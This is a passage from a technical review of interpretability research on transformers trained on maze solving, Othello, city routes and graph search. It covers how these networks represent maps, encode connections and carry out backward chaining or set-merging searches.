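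In the two networks trained on shortest routes, the same method could identify only 13% and 17% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, although both networks represented the direction of the destination fairly well. Vafa and colleagues had used trained linear probes on these networks and identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The apparent lack of a map may therefore depend partly on how one reads the activations, as it did with FloWM.

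The Manhattan results also affect how to interpret the ablation in the 4×4 study. After the destination, the Manhattan input contains only moves, and the random-walk network stores its past positions at those tokens. Erasing the stored positions reduced the accuracy of its current position from 99.8% to 14.8%, while erasing information about the past moves left it at 99.0%. Setting whole tokens to zero would have removed both kinds of information. The route networks on the 4×4 grids might also store positions at their direction tokens. If so, their dependence on these tokens would not show that they lack a map.

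### Data, objective or context?

In both lines of work, networks trained on random walks represent locations more accurately and cope better with unfamiliar situations. Baumgartner and colleagues cannot attribute this to the data alone, because their walk network also had a different objective, much longer inputs and fewer passes through the data than the full-record network. The partial-record network began with the full-record network's weights, so its internal method may be left over from earlier training. To separate these factors, researchers would have to train new networks that differ only in their objective, then others that differ only in the length or type of walk.

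The Manhattan networks allow a closer comparison. The one trained on varied shortest routes and the one trained on random walks both have 1.5 billion parameters and learned by next-token prediction. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify 17% of intersections in the first network and 99.6% in the second. The type of data is the most likely cause, but the comparison isn't perfect because the random walks contained nearly three times as many tokens.

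Changing the training objective has a smaller effect in these experiments. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out that attention lets a transformer look up any earlier token, so next-token prediction does not force it to keep a compact summary of its current situation. They add a small network to predict the transformer's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. Beckmann and colleagues compared networks of the same size trained on random walks with and without this addition. It raised probe accuracy for where streets lead from 82% to 95%, while intersections were almost perfectly identifiable either way.

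Training on random data does not guarantee that a network will use the location information it has learned in a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, a follow-up to the Manhattan study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random movements along a line of two to five positions. With five positions, every network's top prediction was a legal move. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tuned the networks on a few examples. A network that relied on position would give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same place. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.48 and a recurrent network called an LSTM scored 0.78.

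The networks were more likely to treat two positions alike if both positions had the same legal moves, as the three inner positions on a line of five do. The other studies found similar groupings. In the last layers of Baumgartner and colleagues' walk network, cells with the same available moves clustered together, and in the Manhattan network, intersections with the same exits had similar vectors. Vafa and colleagues treat this grouping as a sign that a network has learned less than the full state. Beckmann and colleagues show that a network can group positions this way and still have an accurate map. They also show that the grouping can limit the damage from errors, because a network that mistakes one intersection for another with the same exits will still make a legal move.

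Exploratory data can also be worse than goal-directed data. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) describes language-model agents that learned to predict the results of moves in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, before training with rewards. Agents that learned from random moves later performed substantially worse than agents that learned from their own play. The random examples also all repeated the same sentence of reasoning, so the moves may not explain the whole gap. They may still explain part of it, because random pushes in Sokoban may rarely reach the positions that matter for solving the puzzle, whereas random walks eventually cover a street map.

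## What do transformers trained on mazes represent?

The method behind the main maze studies comes from research on Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, one token per square, and the network learned to predict the next move without receiving the board or the rules. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation could not explain this, because a network trained on data that excluded every game starting with one of the four opening moves still had an error rate of 0.02%.

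Li and colleagues then tried to read the board from the activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, but probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. To test whether the network used this information, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour. The predicted moves changed to match the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors against its legal moves, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions.

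The linear probes had failed because they were trained to identify each disc's colour. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network instead represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc is "mine" before one move and "yours" before the next, so a linear probe for "black" would have to point in opposite directions on alternate moves. Probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. Adding one of these probes' vectors to the activations changed the network's representation of a disc about as reliably as the earlier, more complicated method. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) later found that seven language models trained on Othello learned very similar representations of the board.

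The Sudoku network described earlier shows the same difficulty. Kniazev and Fijalkow could not reliably read the digit in each cell with linear probes, but they could read perfectly which digits were still possible in an empty cell. The probe vectors for two cells in the same row, column or box had a similarity of about 0.33, where 1 means identical directions. For cells that shared two of these groups, the similarity was 0.65. This suggests that the network builds its information about each cell from information about the cell's row, column and box. When a probe fails to find a map, the network may therefore still store one in a form the researchers did not test for.

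A network can also have a map without always relying on it. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the Othello research as a two-step account, in which the network updates its internal board and then uses it to find legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of a game, the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board. Editing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, so they suggest that the network uses several circuits at once.

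### Two maze solvers that walk through walls

Ivanitskiy and colleagues applied this approach to mazes in 2023. They focused on two transformers, named hallway and jirpy. Hallway has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, and was trained on three million mazes without forks. Jirpy has 9.6 million parameters and 12 layers, and was trained on mazes of various sizes with many forks.

They tested both networks on new 6×6 mazes that were forkless, loop-free, or loop-free with about 10% of the remaining inner walls then opened.

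| Mazes | Network | Exact shortest route | No walls crossed | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forkless | Hallway | 38.3% | 54.3% | 87.1% |
| Forkless | Jirpy | 38.7% | 53.5% | 64.5% |
| Loop-free | Hallway | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.5% |
| Loop-free | Jirpy | 82.4% | 84.0% | 99.2% |
| With loops | Hallway | 24.2% | 49.6% | 92.6% |
| With loops | Jirpy | 70.7% | 87.1% | 100.0% |

Hallway reached the target in 94.5% of loop-free mazes but kept to open passages in only 37.5%, so in at least 57% it reached the target by going through a wall. In the 3×3 example maze, this would mean going straight down from (0,0) to (2,0) in two steps instead of taking the six-step open route.

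Jirpy avoided walls much better on 6×6 mazes, but not on larger ones. On loop-free 7×7 mazes, which had more connections than those it had trained on, it still reached the target 98.4% of the time but avoided walls only 29.7% of the time. Ending a path at the target is evidently easier to learn than following the connections. The target always appears in its own marked part of the input, so a network can copy it without working out a route.

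Hallway's low score on forkless mazes, the type it trained on, is more surprising. It did worst at choosing the first direction, but it also made simpler mistakes, beginning with the wrong cell in 9% of mazes and failing to stop at the end of the route in about 13%. Ivanitskiy and colleagues suggest that the descriptions of 6×6 mazes may have been shorter than those in its training data.

### What the 2023 study found inside

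Although the cell tokens contain no information about geometry, nearby cells tended to have similar embeddings after training, at least over short distances. The embeddings are the same for every maze, so (0,0) and (1,0) are equally similar whether or not there is a wall between them. Information about walls has to come from later stages, which combine tokens.

To find the heads that help produce the path, the researchers measured how much each head's output pointed towards the embedding of the correct next token and away from the average of the others. They then looked at where the highest-scoring heads attend. One head in hallway's last layer, which they call an adjacency head, attends mostly to cells that are one open passage away from the current cell.

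The adjacency head also gives some attention to cells three, five or more steps away, and the distance is nearly always odd. This happens because it sometimes attends to neighbours on the other side of a wall. If we colour the grid like a chessboard, every step changes colour, so any route between neighbouring cells has an odd number of steps. In the example maze, a wall separates the neighbours (0,1) and (1,1), and the open route between them takes three steps. Attention to such cells might explain some of the paths that go through walls, but the researchers did not test this.

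Another head in the same layer attends to earlier appearances of the current cell, which would help the network look up the cell's connections. A head in the second layer attends to the marker that closes the target part of the input, perhaps to help find the target. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2024) call the evidence for adjacency heads preliminary in *Linearly Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, a shorter version of the study.

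Linear probes could reconstruct the mazes given to one network, jirpy, from the single vector at the marker that opens the path. The vector contains 256 numbers, and a 6×6 maze has 60 inner boundaries that can be open or closed. The best probes in the study were more than 90% accurate. Always guessing "wall" on the outer border and "open" everywhere else would be right 65% of the time on a loop-free 6×6 maze. But even 95% accuracy would leave about seven of the 144 cell sides wrong, and a single wrong wall can change the route.

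Probe accuracy peaked at layer 2 and then declined. The researchers also used the tuned lens, a method that learns to convert each layer's activations into an estimate of the network's final output. In these estimates, neighbours of the current cell gained probability in the early layers. After layer 2, neighbours connected by an open passage gained more than those behind a wall. Jirpy's predictions therefore began to reflect the walls at about the layer where the maze was easiest to decode.

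### Decodable, but is it used?

Ivanitskiy and colleagues also probed jirpy at different points during training. The maze became easier to decode during the same periods when the network's ability to solve new mazes improved most sharply. They describe this as "suggestive but incomplete evidence" that the representation affects the network's behaviour. A general improvement in the early layers could have caused both changes, even if the later layers never used the map in the form that the probes detect.

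Other networks in the study make the relationship less clear. Some solved mazes well even though the probes could not decode a map from them, but the very best networks all had a decodable map. Hallway never developed one. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues conclude on their poster for *Structured Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* that training a network to follow paths instead of solving mazes does not lead to a world model.

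This is plausible, since a network that only follows corridors can look up one connection at a time. But hallway and jirpy differ in too many ways for the comparison to establish it. Jirpy is eight times larger and was trained on more varied mazes. Its training counted only errors in the path, while hallway's counted errors in the whole sequence, including the randomly ordered list of connections. The probes also looked for walls in a particular form, and the Othello research shows how much that choice can matter.

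A transformer trained on routes through Manhattan developed in a similar way to jirpy. Beckmann and colleagues found that it first learned which moves were legal and the direction of the destination. Only later did it learn to tell individual intersections apart, and its performance after detours improved as it did. This relationship did not hold across finished networks. A smaller network reached its destination in 77.5% of detour tests and a larger one in 63.1%, although their internal maps were about equally accurate.

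The 2023 findings also come from different networks. The adjacency head is in hallway, which has no decodable map, while the reconstructed mazes come from jirpy, so the findings cannot be combined to show that an adjacency head reads from the map. To show that a network uses its map, researchers had to change the map and see whether the path changed too. Spies and colleagues report that earlier attempts to do this with directions found by linear probes had failed.

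### Collecting the connections

Spies and colleagues published their own study in December 2024 and revised it in March 2025. They trained many transformers and chose two, Stan and Terry, to examine more closely. Both have six layers. Stan has eight attention heads per layer and solved 96.6% of mazes, while Terry has four and solved 94.3%.

The important difference between Stan and Terry is how they encode the order of tokens. Stan learns a vector for each position in the sequence and adds it to the token's embedding. Terry uses rotary embeddings, which rotate every head's query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position and add nothing to the residual stream. Position affects the match between a query and a key only through the difference between their angles, so "three tokens back" is the same relationship everywhere in the sequence.

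Each connection takes four tokens in the input:

```
(1,1)  ↔  (2,1)  ;
  3    2    1    0     tokens back from the semicolon
```

Some heads in the first layer attend from each semicolon to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two connected cells. Three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's do this. They copy information about the cells to the semicolon, so later layers can read the connection from a single vector instead of several tokens.

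Stan's three heads are the ones described earlier that divide the cells into even and odd by the sum of row and column. In the connection above, (1,1) is even and (2,1) is odd. One head copies the even cell, and another copies the odd cell, sometimes together with the third. The result is the same if the list gives the connection as (2,1) ↔ (1,1), which is useful because the order of the two cells is random.

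The weights explain how a head finds the right cell. Stan adds position vectors to token embeddings, so the match between a query and a key has one part that depends on the tokens and another that depends on their positions. In the head that handles even cells, the token part is highest between the semicolon's query and the keys of even cells, and the position part is higher for tokens one or three places back. Together, the two parts make the head attend to whichever of the two nearby cells is even.

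This arrangement changes after about position 100 in the sequence, where Stan's heads attend five and seven tokens back instead, so each semicolon collects the previous connection. The list for a full 5×5 maze ends just before that point, so the pattern never changes in loop-free mazes of that size. The change might be connected with Stan's difficulty with longer inputs, although the study does not test this.

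Terry's heads also seem to specialise in even or odd cells, but only in parts of the grid, and the division is much less clear.

### One feature or two for each connection

Attention patterns show where heads copy from, but not how the network stores the result. Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream after the first layer. When they replaced the original activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions, the networks behaved as before, so the reconstructions had kept what the later layers needed. But this test alone could not show which of the 2,048 features represented which connection.

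The researchers first compared the features in mazes with and without a given connection. This worked for some connections but not for others. Adding or removing a connection can also change the path, so features related to the path changed too. The relevant features also changed by different amounts, so they were difficult to identify by the size of the change.

They solved this problem with decision trees, which classify examples through a series of tests, such as whether a feature exceeds some value. For every possible connection, they trained a tree on 10,000 examples, half of which contained the connection. The tree used the features at a semicolon to predict whether that semicolon followed the connection. The features it tested were the ones that carried the information.

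In Terry, one feature was almost always enough. For instance, the feature for (4,4)–(4,5) becomes active at the semicolon after that connection and stays at zero after others. In Stan, the trees needed two features, one specific to the connection and one that appeared in the trees for all connections. A second autoencoder trained on Stan produced the same arrangement, so it was not an accident of one training run.

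Spies and colleagues suspect that Stan's general feature comes from its position vectors. These enter the residual stream at the start, so the vector at a semicolon contains both the semicolon's position in the list and the connection. If the network separates the two imperfectly, the first feature can't be interpreted without a second. Terry's position encoding keeps this information out of the residual stream, so the connection can have its own direction. This explanation fits both networks, but Spies and colleagues examined only one network of each type in this detail, and the two also have different numbers of heads. A better test would compare networks with the same number of heads across several random seeds.

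The two-part code would also explain why the earlier interventions failed. A linear probe trained to detect a connection in a network like Stan finds one direction that mixes the specific feature with the general one, so moving the activations along that direction changes both. Because the general feature is involved in every connection, the edit may disturb the network's representation of the rest of the maze, even if the probe detects the connection accurately.

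### Do the heads write these features?

The heads and the features came from separate analyses, so Spies and colleagues could check whether they agreed. If the three heads in Stan create the feature for (1,1)–(2,1), it should be possible to calculate the feature's direction from their weights:

direction = sum over heads and cells of (attention to the cell × what the head writes for that cell)

The researchers took the attention values from 100 mazes and everything else from the weights. The calculated directions agreed very well with the autoencoder's, but only after the researchers combined each connection's own feature with −0.6 times the general one. They chose −0.6 to make the agreement as close as possible, which makes the result a little less impressive, though one adjustable number could not by itself match each connection to the right direction.

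Similar directions do not prove that a head produces a feature, especially because the first layer's feed-forward part acts between the heads and the point where the autoencoder reads the activations. The researchers therefore used activation patching. At the semicolon for a given connection, they replaced one head's output with its average over mazes without that connection and measured how much the connection's feature changed.

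Patching attention heads in Stan showed that its features depended on the heads that handle the cells in question, and the effects followed the same chessboard pattern as the attention analysis. In Terry, patching the heads also affected the features, but with no obvious pattern. Stan's heads are therefore easier to interpret than Terry's because they divide the work clearly, but its features are harder to interpret because they form a more complicated code.

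### Adding and removing connections

For each connection, Spies and colleagues changed the corresponding feature inside the network on 200 examples. To add a connection, they set its feature to the highest value observed in a small set of mazes. An absent connection has no semicolon of its own, so they did this at every semicolon in the list. To remove one, they set its feature to zero. They counted an intervention as successful if the network then behaved as though it had received the altered maze. In one example, they switched on Terry's feature for (1,2)–(1,3), and Terry's path went through the new opening.

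These results answer the question the 2023 study left open. The features affect the path as a map should, at least in many cases. Success also requires more than a local change, because adding a connection to a loop-free maze whose cells are all connected creates a loop, and the network must then find the shorter of two routes. Neither network had trained on mazes with loops.

In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases. The researchers changed only the connection's own feature and left the general one alone, so a more complete edit might work more often. The size of the change also matters, since most additions were less successful when they used a fixed value of 10 for every feature. In their examples for (4,4)–(4,5), the strongest activation was about 4.7 in Terry and 12.0 in Stan, so a value of 10 would be far too high for Terry and somewhat low for Stan.

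These additions sometimes worked even though Stan failed on mazes with longer lists than those in training, which suggests that it failed because of how it encodes position. The study's other networks support this explanation, since all those with learned position vectors also failed on the longer lists, and only networks with rotary embeddings could solve any of these mazes.

Adding connections worked better than removing them. Spies and colleagues suggest that the networks may depend more on signs that a connection is present than on signs that it is absent. Stan scored zero on removing connections, but this is not evidence about whether removing a feature works, because Stan failed on the test inputs even without the intervention. Removing a connection from the route of a loop-free maze leaves no route, so the test mazes needed an extra connection, which made the list of connections longer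 than Stan could process.

That leaves Terry as the only evidence for the asymmetry, and there too the two kinds of intervention were not equally demanding. The researchers switched on an added connection at every semicolon, which made dozens of copies available to later layers. A removed connection had been active at only one semicolon, and its two cells were still next to each other in the input, so a later layer might have been able to collect them again.

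The correct routes also differ in length. Adding a connection changes the shortest route only if it creates a shortcut, whereas removing one from the route forces a detour. In the example maze, opening (0,0)–(1,0) shortens the route from six steps to two, and closing it again makes the network write a six-step route. The network has more chances to make a mistake on a longer route. To test the asymmetry properly, researchers could add a connection at a single semicolon, block later layers from reading the original cells after a removal, and compare routes of equal length.

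### From a map to a route

The studies explain the beginning of the computation much better than the rest. In Stan and Terry, the first layer collects each connection at its semicolon, and changing the resulting features can change the path. By layer 2 in jirpy, the whole maze is readable at the marker that opens the path. Neither study shows how the later layers combine the connections to decide which branch of a fork leads to the target.

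The Manhattan network solves part of this problem by storing the streets in its weights. This works because its map is the same for every journey, whereas a maze network has to assemble a new map from each input. Beckmann and colleagues tested the stored streets by adding the vector for an intersection to the activations and giving the network a move. For 76.6% of streets, the vector for the correct next intersection grew the most.

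The Manhattan network chooses among legal moves using a kind of compass that represents the direction of the destination. When the researchers fixed the compass in a chosen direction, the route followed that direction over the next 12 moves, with a median deviation of about 18 degrees. A compass works well on a street grid, where few streets are dead ends, but it would fail at the second fork in the 3×3 maze, at (1,1). The target (2,0) is diagonally down and to the left, so the compass would favour down and left equally, but moving down leads to a dead end.

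A maze network needs information about what lies beyond the fork. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) suggests how it might get this, based on transformers that learn to find a reward in tree-shaped mazes. Probes could identify which stored steps belonged to the route, and the results suggest that the network marks these steps in order, starting nearest the reward. If Stan or Terry did something similar, the semicolons of connections near the target would carry such a mark in earlier layers than the semicolons of connections farther away. A probe could test for this pattern. If it is there, erasing the mark at one semicolon should make the network take a wrong turn at the fork before it.

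## Do transformers learn to search for a path?

The researchers who began training transformers on mazes in 2023 wanted to know how a network chooses a direction at a fork. It might search, working out where the branches lead before choosing one, or it might rely on heuristics, such as recognising a pattern of passages that usually lies on the right route. It can also do both, searching a few steps ahead and using heuristics for the rest. The maze studies found maps inside the networks, but not the procedure that turns a map into a route. Most of what researchers know about that procedure comes from transformers trained on other graphs.

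Choosing correctly at forks is weak evidence that a network searches for a path. In the 3×3 example maze, a network could choose correctly at both forks by avoiding any cell that has no other exit and is not the target. This rule rejects (2,2) and (2,1). It also solves the altered version of the maze, where moving sideways fails. But it looks only one step ahead, so it would not rule out a longer dead end.

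*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) measures this kind of difficulty by the lookahead, which is how far a solver has to search to tell the right branch from the wrong ones. A solver can do this either by finding the goal or by ruling out the alternatives, so the lookahead is the distance to the goal or the length of the longest wrong branch, whichever is smaller. At (1,2), the goal is three steps away but the wrong branch ends after one, so the lookahead is 1. It is also 1 at (1,1), so neither fork on the six-step route requires more than one step of search.

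High accuracy on graphs with long wrong branches would be better evidence of search, especially if the branches are longer than those in training. Researchers can also look inside the network for intermediate results, such as the cells beyond a fork, and change one to see whether the network's choice of path changes as it would under the supposed algorithm.

### Climbing back from the goal

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a six-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. They trained it on trees of 16 nodes in which each node has at most two children. The input lists the tree's edges, each from parent to child, followed by a goal and the root. The transformer then writes the path from the root to the goal, which is always a leaf (a node without children). After training on 150,000 trees, it wrote the whole path correctly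 for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones.

The 3×3 maze becomes a tree of this type if every connection points away from the start. Each cell then has only one parent, so a network can find the route by starting at the target and repeatedly looking up the parent.

In the first layer, the head copies each parent's name to its child's position, much as the heads in Stan and Terry collect both cells of a connection at a semicolon. It also copies the goal to the last position in the input, where the network makes its prediction. In each later layer, the head finds the edge leading to the most recently added node and copies that edge's parent to the last position. Brinkmann and colleagues call this backward chaining. When the path has reached (1,2), the network would start with (2,0), add (1,0) in layer 2 and add (1,1) in layer 3. Since (1,1) is a child of (1,2), it is the next step.

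Six layers allow the network to climb five edges. The researchers tested this account by causal scrubbing, swapping each head's output between trees that had the same node in the relevant place. For layer 3, that place is two edges above the goal. The swaps preserved nearly all of the network's performance when the goal was at most five steps away.

For more distant goals, the network also climbs from other nodes at the same time. It stores these partial paths at positions it no longer needs, such as commas, and joins them later. At the start of the example maze, one position might hold (2,0), (1,0), (1,1) and another might hold (1,1), (1,2), (0,2), (0,1). Both contain (1,1), so the network can combine them into a chain that reaches the first step. Replacing the stored paths with paths from other trees had no effect when the goal was up to four steps away, almost no effect at five steps,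 and a large effect beyond that.

As a fallback, the network's last two layers also raise the scores of any children of the current node that have children of their own, which is essentially the dead-end rule above. This helps on long paths, which have fewer branches in trees of a fixed size. The network therefore does a complete search when the goal is near and combines a partial search with this heuristic when the goal is far. Brinkmann and colleagues trained the network on shuffled edge lists but analysed only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. Other orders seemed to produce minor variations of the same mechanisms.

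### Merging what each node can reach

A transformer can also search from every node at once. Saparov and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on graphs with one-way connections and no loops. A node in these graphs can have several parents, unlike in a tree, and several routes can lead to the goal. The network outputs only the next node.

Without assuming a particular algorithm in advance, the researchers changed the attention weights one at a time for each input to find those that affected the answer. They then altered the input to find what information each of those weights depended on. In the algorithm they recovered, each node's vector stores a set of nodes reachable from it. Each layer merges a node's set with the set of another node at the edge of that set. If both sets extend two steps, the merged set extends four, so the range can double with each layer.

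The table shows both algorithms running from (0,0) on the 3×3 maze, with all connections pointing away from the start and assuming that each layer merges the largest sets available.

| Layer | Backward chaining: newest cell in the chain | Merging: farthest cells in the set of (0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2,0), the target | (0,1), one step away |
| 2 | (1,0) | (0,2), two steps away |
| 3 | (1,1) | (1,1) and (2,2), four steps away |
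| 4 | (1,2) | (2,0), six steps away |
| 5 | (0,2) | – |
| 6 | (0,1) | – |

Merging reaches the target in layer 4, whereas a single backward chain needs all six layers to reach (0,1). Choosing a branch at the forks takes even fewer layers. The network can choose between (1,1) and (2,2) after layer 2, because by then the set of (1,1) includes the target, while the set of (2,2) contains only (2,2).

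The trained networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. Saparov and colleagues point out that training did not push the networks to merge larger ones, because they had more layers than their graphs required. The analysis found the algorithm for almost all inputs to the trained networks, but not in an untrained network. It counted the algorithm as found for an input if an unbroken series of merges connected every node on the path to the output. The networks may also have used heuristics on some of the same inputs.

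### The right training graphs

Whether a network learns to search depends heavily on its training graphs. Saparov and colleagues found that randomly generated graphs usually had a lookahead of 1 or 2, and networks trained on them did badly even at a lookahead of 5. The researchers therefore built a "balanced" set in which all lookaheads were equally common and extra nodes made simple rules unreliable. A network trained on this set was nearly perfect on every type of graph they tested. Another, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, could also handle 13 and 14, but nothing larger.

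Even with balanced data, the share of training runs in which an eight-layer network learned the task fell towards zero as the graphs grew. For graphs of up to 31 nodes, larger networks did not consistently need less training. Letting the network write out the steps of its search made the task easier to learn, but training still became harder on larger graphs. The researchers leave open whether much larger networks, or training that starts with easy graphs, would do better.

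Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, offer a theory of when training produces an algorithm and when it produces a heuristic. Their networks predict whether a route connects two nodes in a graph with two-way connections. A graph's diameter is the length of the longest of the shortest routes between its connected nodes. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve every graph with a diameter of up to 3^L, which is 9 for two layers and 27 for three. If its weights are not negative, it cannot solve every graph beyond that limit. In experiments without this restriction, networks with two and three layers were at least 99% accurate up to the predicted distance and unreliable beyond it. A standard two-layer transformer had the same limit.

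The 3×3 maze has a diameter of 6, so two layers would be enough to tell that its cells are connected. But in a maze without isolated cells, the cells are always connected, and knowing this does not show which way to go.

A network that can represent the algorithm may not learn it. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random 20-node graphs, and the models solved nearly all new graphs of the same type. On graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, the models got almost none completely right, even though nodes in the same chain are at most nine steps apart.

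According to the theory, the networks had learned a shortcut based on counting each node's connections. In random graphs, two nodes with many connections usually belong to the same connected part, so the shortcut often gives the right answer. If many training graphs contain connected nodes farther apart than the network can trace, the algorithm fails on those pairs and the shortcut often succeeds, so training strengthens the shortcut. Training on disconnected graphs weakens the shortcut, because it predicts routes that do not exist in them.

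The remedy is to remove graphs beyond the network's limit from training. With those graphs removed, the standard two-layer transformer could also solve the separate chains. Removing too many graphs is harmful, though. A one-layer network with a limit of 3 did not learn to handle distances of 3 if its training graphs stopped at 2. This fits the results on lookahead. Hard examples help as long as the network has enough layers to solve them, but training on harder ones rewards guessing.

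### What an extra layer adds

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) studies networks that write out each step of their search. They use depth-first search, as the usual maze generator does, so they backtrack whenever they run out of unvisited neighbours. On the example maze, such a network might write (1,2), (2,2), (1,2), (1,1), entering the dead end before it finds the right branch. The transformers trained on mazes have to leave out such detours, so they must do any searching before they write the next cell.

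Two layers are enough to write out the search. The first copies information from each token to the next, so that each connection and each past move is available at a single position. In the second, one head gives a high score to the current node's neighbours and cancels the score of those already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the node the search came from, so the search returns there only when no unvisited neighbour remains. A single layer could do the same only with much larger attention outputs. On graphs with many connections, the information in these outputs would have to grow with the square of the number of nodes.

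With more layers, a network can avoid some dead ends. For k ≥ 3 layers, Ma and Sojoudi construct a network with a look-ahead of 1 + 2^(k−3), which is 2, 3, 5 and 9 for three to six layers. With four layers, the look-ahead is 3, so the network can check whether an unvisited neighbour is within two steps of the target. At (1,2), the neighbour (1,1) is within two steps and (2,2) is not, so four layers are enough to choose correctly.

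A fifth layer could make the choice worse. The look-ahead is then 5, so any neighbour within four steps of the target passes the check. If passages work in both directions, (2,2) is four steps from the target by way of the fork, so both neighbours pass and the network takes whichever comes first in a fixed order. The researchers therefore do not claim that a longer look-ahead makes the search faster. They prove a bound on the search's length only for a version that picks the neighbour nearest the target.

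The range triples with each layer in one theory and doubles in the other because attention compares different things. In the connectivity network, it can compare the sets of two nodes. If each set extends r steps, they overlap when the nodes are up to 2r steps apart. One node then copies the other's set, which extends another r steps, for a total of 3r. In the depth-first network, a node looks up the nodes in its set by name and copies their sets, so the range grows from r to 2r. Comparing sets would not work as simply when connections have a direction, because two nodes that both lead to a third do not necessarily lead to each other. Also, 3^L is an upper limit, whereas 1 + 2^(k−3) is the range one particular design achieves, and a better design might reach further.

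Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can produce the two-layer search. In an experiment, the trained model eventually made a valid move in all 64,325 test situations from 300 random graphs. But they fixed the first layer in advance, trained only the part of the second layer that controls where attention goes, and used relabelled copies of one small graph as training data. They do not show that training would produce the longer look-ahead.

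### How deep a search can training discover?

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested this on star graphs, whose equal arms give no clue to the right first move. Each network had to name the first node on the correct arm without writing intermediate steps. It trained on arms of only one length, so it could not learn a short search and then extend it. The researchers counted a network as successful at a given depth if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of arms.

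An eight-layer transformer with 1.6 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached a depth of three steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan had reported complete failure on similar graphs with longer arms. Fine-tuning GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, language models thousands of times larger, increased the depth only to five steps. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven with worked examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off. Larger models did handle graphs with many arms much better than smaller ones.

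Models seem to have more trouble discovering the method than carrying it out. Language models fine-tuned directly on arms of six, seven or eight steps only guessed, but those that had trained on shorter arms could handle up to eight steps. When they failed on arms longer than those in training, they often named a later node on the correct arm instead of the first, as if they had worked back from the goal and stopped too early. For Qwen2.5-7B, 95% of errors were of this type. When the training examples spelled out the steps back from the goal, models solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

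Attention in the small transformer also suggests a backward search. On graphs with three or more arms, successful networks concentrated their attention on the correct arm, while failed networks spread it evenly over all the arms. The researchers describe a clear backward order across the layers of the successful networks. Huang and colleagues trained networks to predict two tokens at once and found a similar backward pattern in an eight-layer transformer on graphs with five arms. Both observations are weaker evidence than the interventions on trees.

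These results are compatible with the much deeper searches in the balanced graphs, where easy and hard problems appeared together, so a network could learn one step of the method and then repeat it. A different training signal can also help. According to *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026), ordinary transformers learned star graphs perfectly when they also had to predict the graph's description, though some sizes remained too hard for the training budget. The ceiling of three to seven steps therefore applies to learning from final answers at a single depth, not to transformers in general.

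### Finding routes without tracing them

Some transformers find short paths without searching step by step. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to find shortest paths in graphs of up to ten nodes. Their input, like that of the maze transformers, lists two-way connections in random order, with a special token after each. One network solved 99.42% of the test problems, and the researchers found no sign of a step-by-step search.

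Instead, the first layer gives each connection a position in an abstract space, where connections that are close in the graph tend to be close too. In the second layer, some heads attend to the connections at the current node and others to those at the target. The network appears to choose the connection at the current node that is closest to one at the target. At (1,2) in the example maze, the connection to (1,1) is two connections away from the target's only connection, (1,0)–(2,0), and the connection to (2,2) is three away, so the network would go to (1,1).

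The researchers wrote this procedure as an ordinary program, with coordinates computed by a standard method (the eigenvectors of a matrix that records which connections share a node). It solved 99.32% of the test problems, and distances between these coordinates correlated at 0.92 with distances inside the network. The account also implies that storing the positions should require vectors with at least as many numbers as the graph has connections, and a ten-node graph can have 45. As predicted, networks with 64 numbers per vector learned the task, while one with 32 did so only when the researchers limited the graphs to fewer connections.

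This procedure uses the whole graph to choose each move, so it is more than a local heuristic, but it does not build a route in advance. *Towards an Understanding of Stepwise Inference in Transformers* (2024) describes a related method, similar to the compass in the Manhattan network, in which node embeddings reflect distance from the goal. Both methods can fail when distances are only approximate. Cohen and colleagues found that most errors occurred when several other routes were almost as short as the best one.

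Other networks rely partly on memory. Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, trained five-layer transformers on small graphs taken from one larger graph. Circuit tracing replaces a network's feed-forward layers with substitutes in which only a few features are active at a time, then follows how these features contribute to an answer. For the path 4, 5, 7, the trace showed that the network combined the connections 4–5 and 5–7 before it predicted 5. The network combined connections in later layers when the graphs had more of them.

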